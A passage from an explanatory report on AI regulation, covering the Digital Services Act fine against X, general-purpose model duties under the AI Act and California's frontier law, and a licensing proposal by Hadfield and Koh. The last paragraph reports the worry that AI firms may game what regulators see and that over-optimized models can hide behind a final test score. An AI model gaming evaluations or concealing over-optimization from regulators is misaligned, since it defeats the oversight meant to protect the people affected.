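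The Digital Services Act is more relevant to advertising. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommendation and ad-selection systems, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for faults in X's public archive of advertisements. The fine was for transparency failures and did not cover harm from ad ranking. Trading firms are subject to separate risk rules, such as the one Knight Capital broke.

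Some AI rules apply only to general models. The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A firm that trains a small model to sell loans has neither set of duties, however strongly it optimizes the model. If it builds the service on a large general model instead, the duties fall mainly on that model's developer, who did not choose the sales target.

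Hadfield and Koh suggest that regulators may need to license AI agents for particular fields, such as law or finance, and set standards for their training and testing. Regulators could license narrow services before anyone suffers a loss. But Hadfield and Koh warn that AI firms may manipulate the information they give regulators, as financial firms tend to game official stress tests. A regulator that saw only the final score would miss the over-optimization that licensing was meant to prevent, so it would also need access to the training data and methods.
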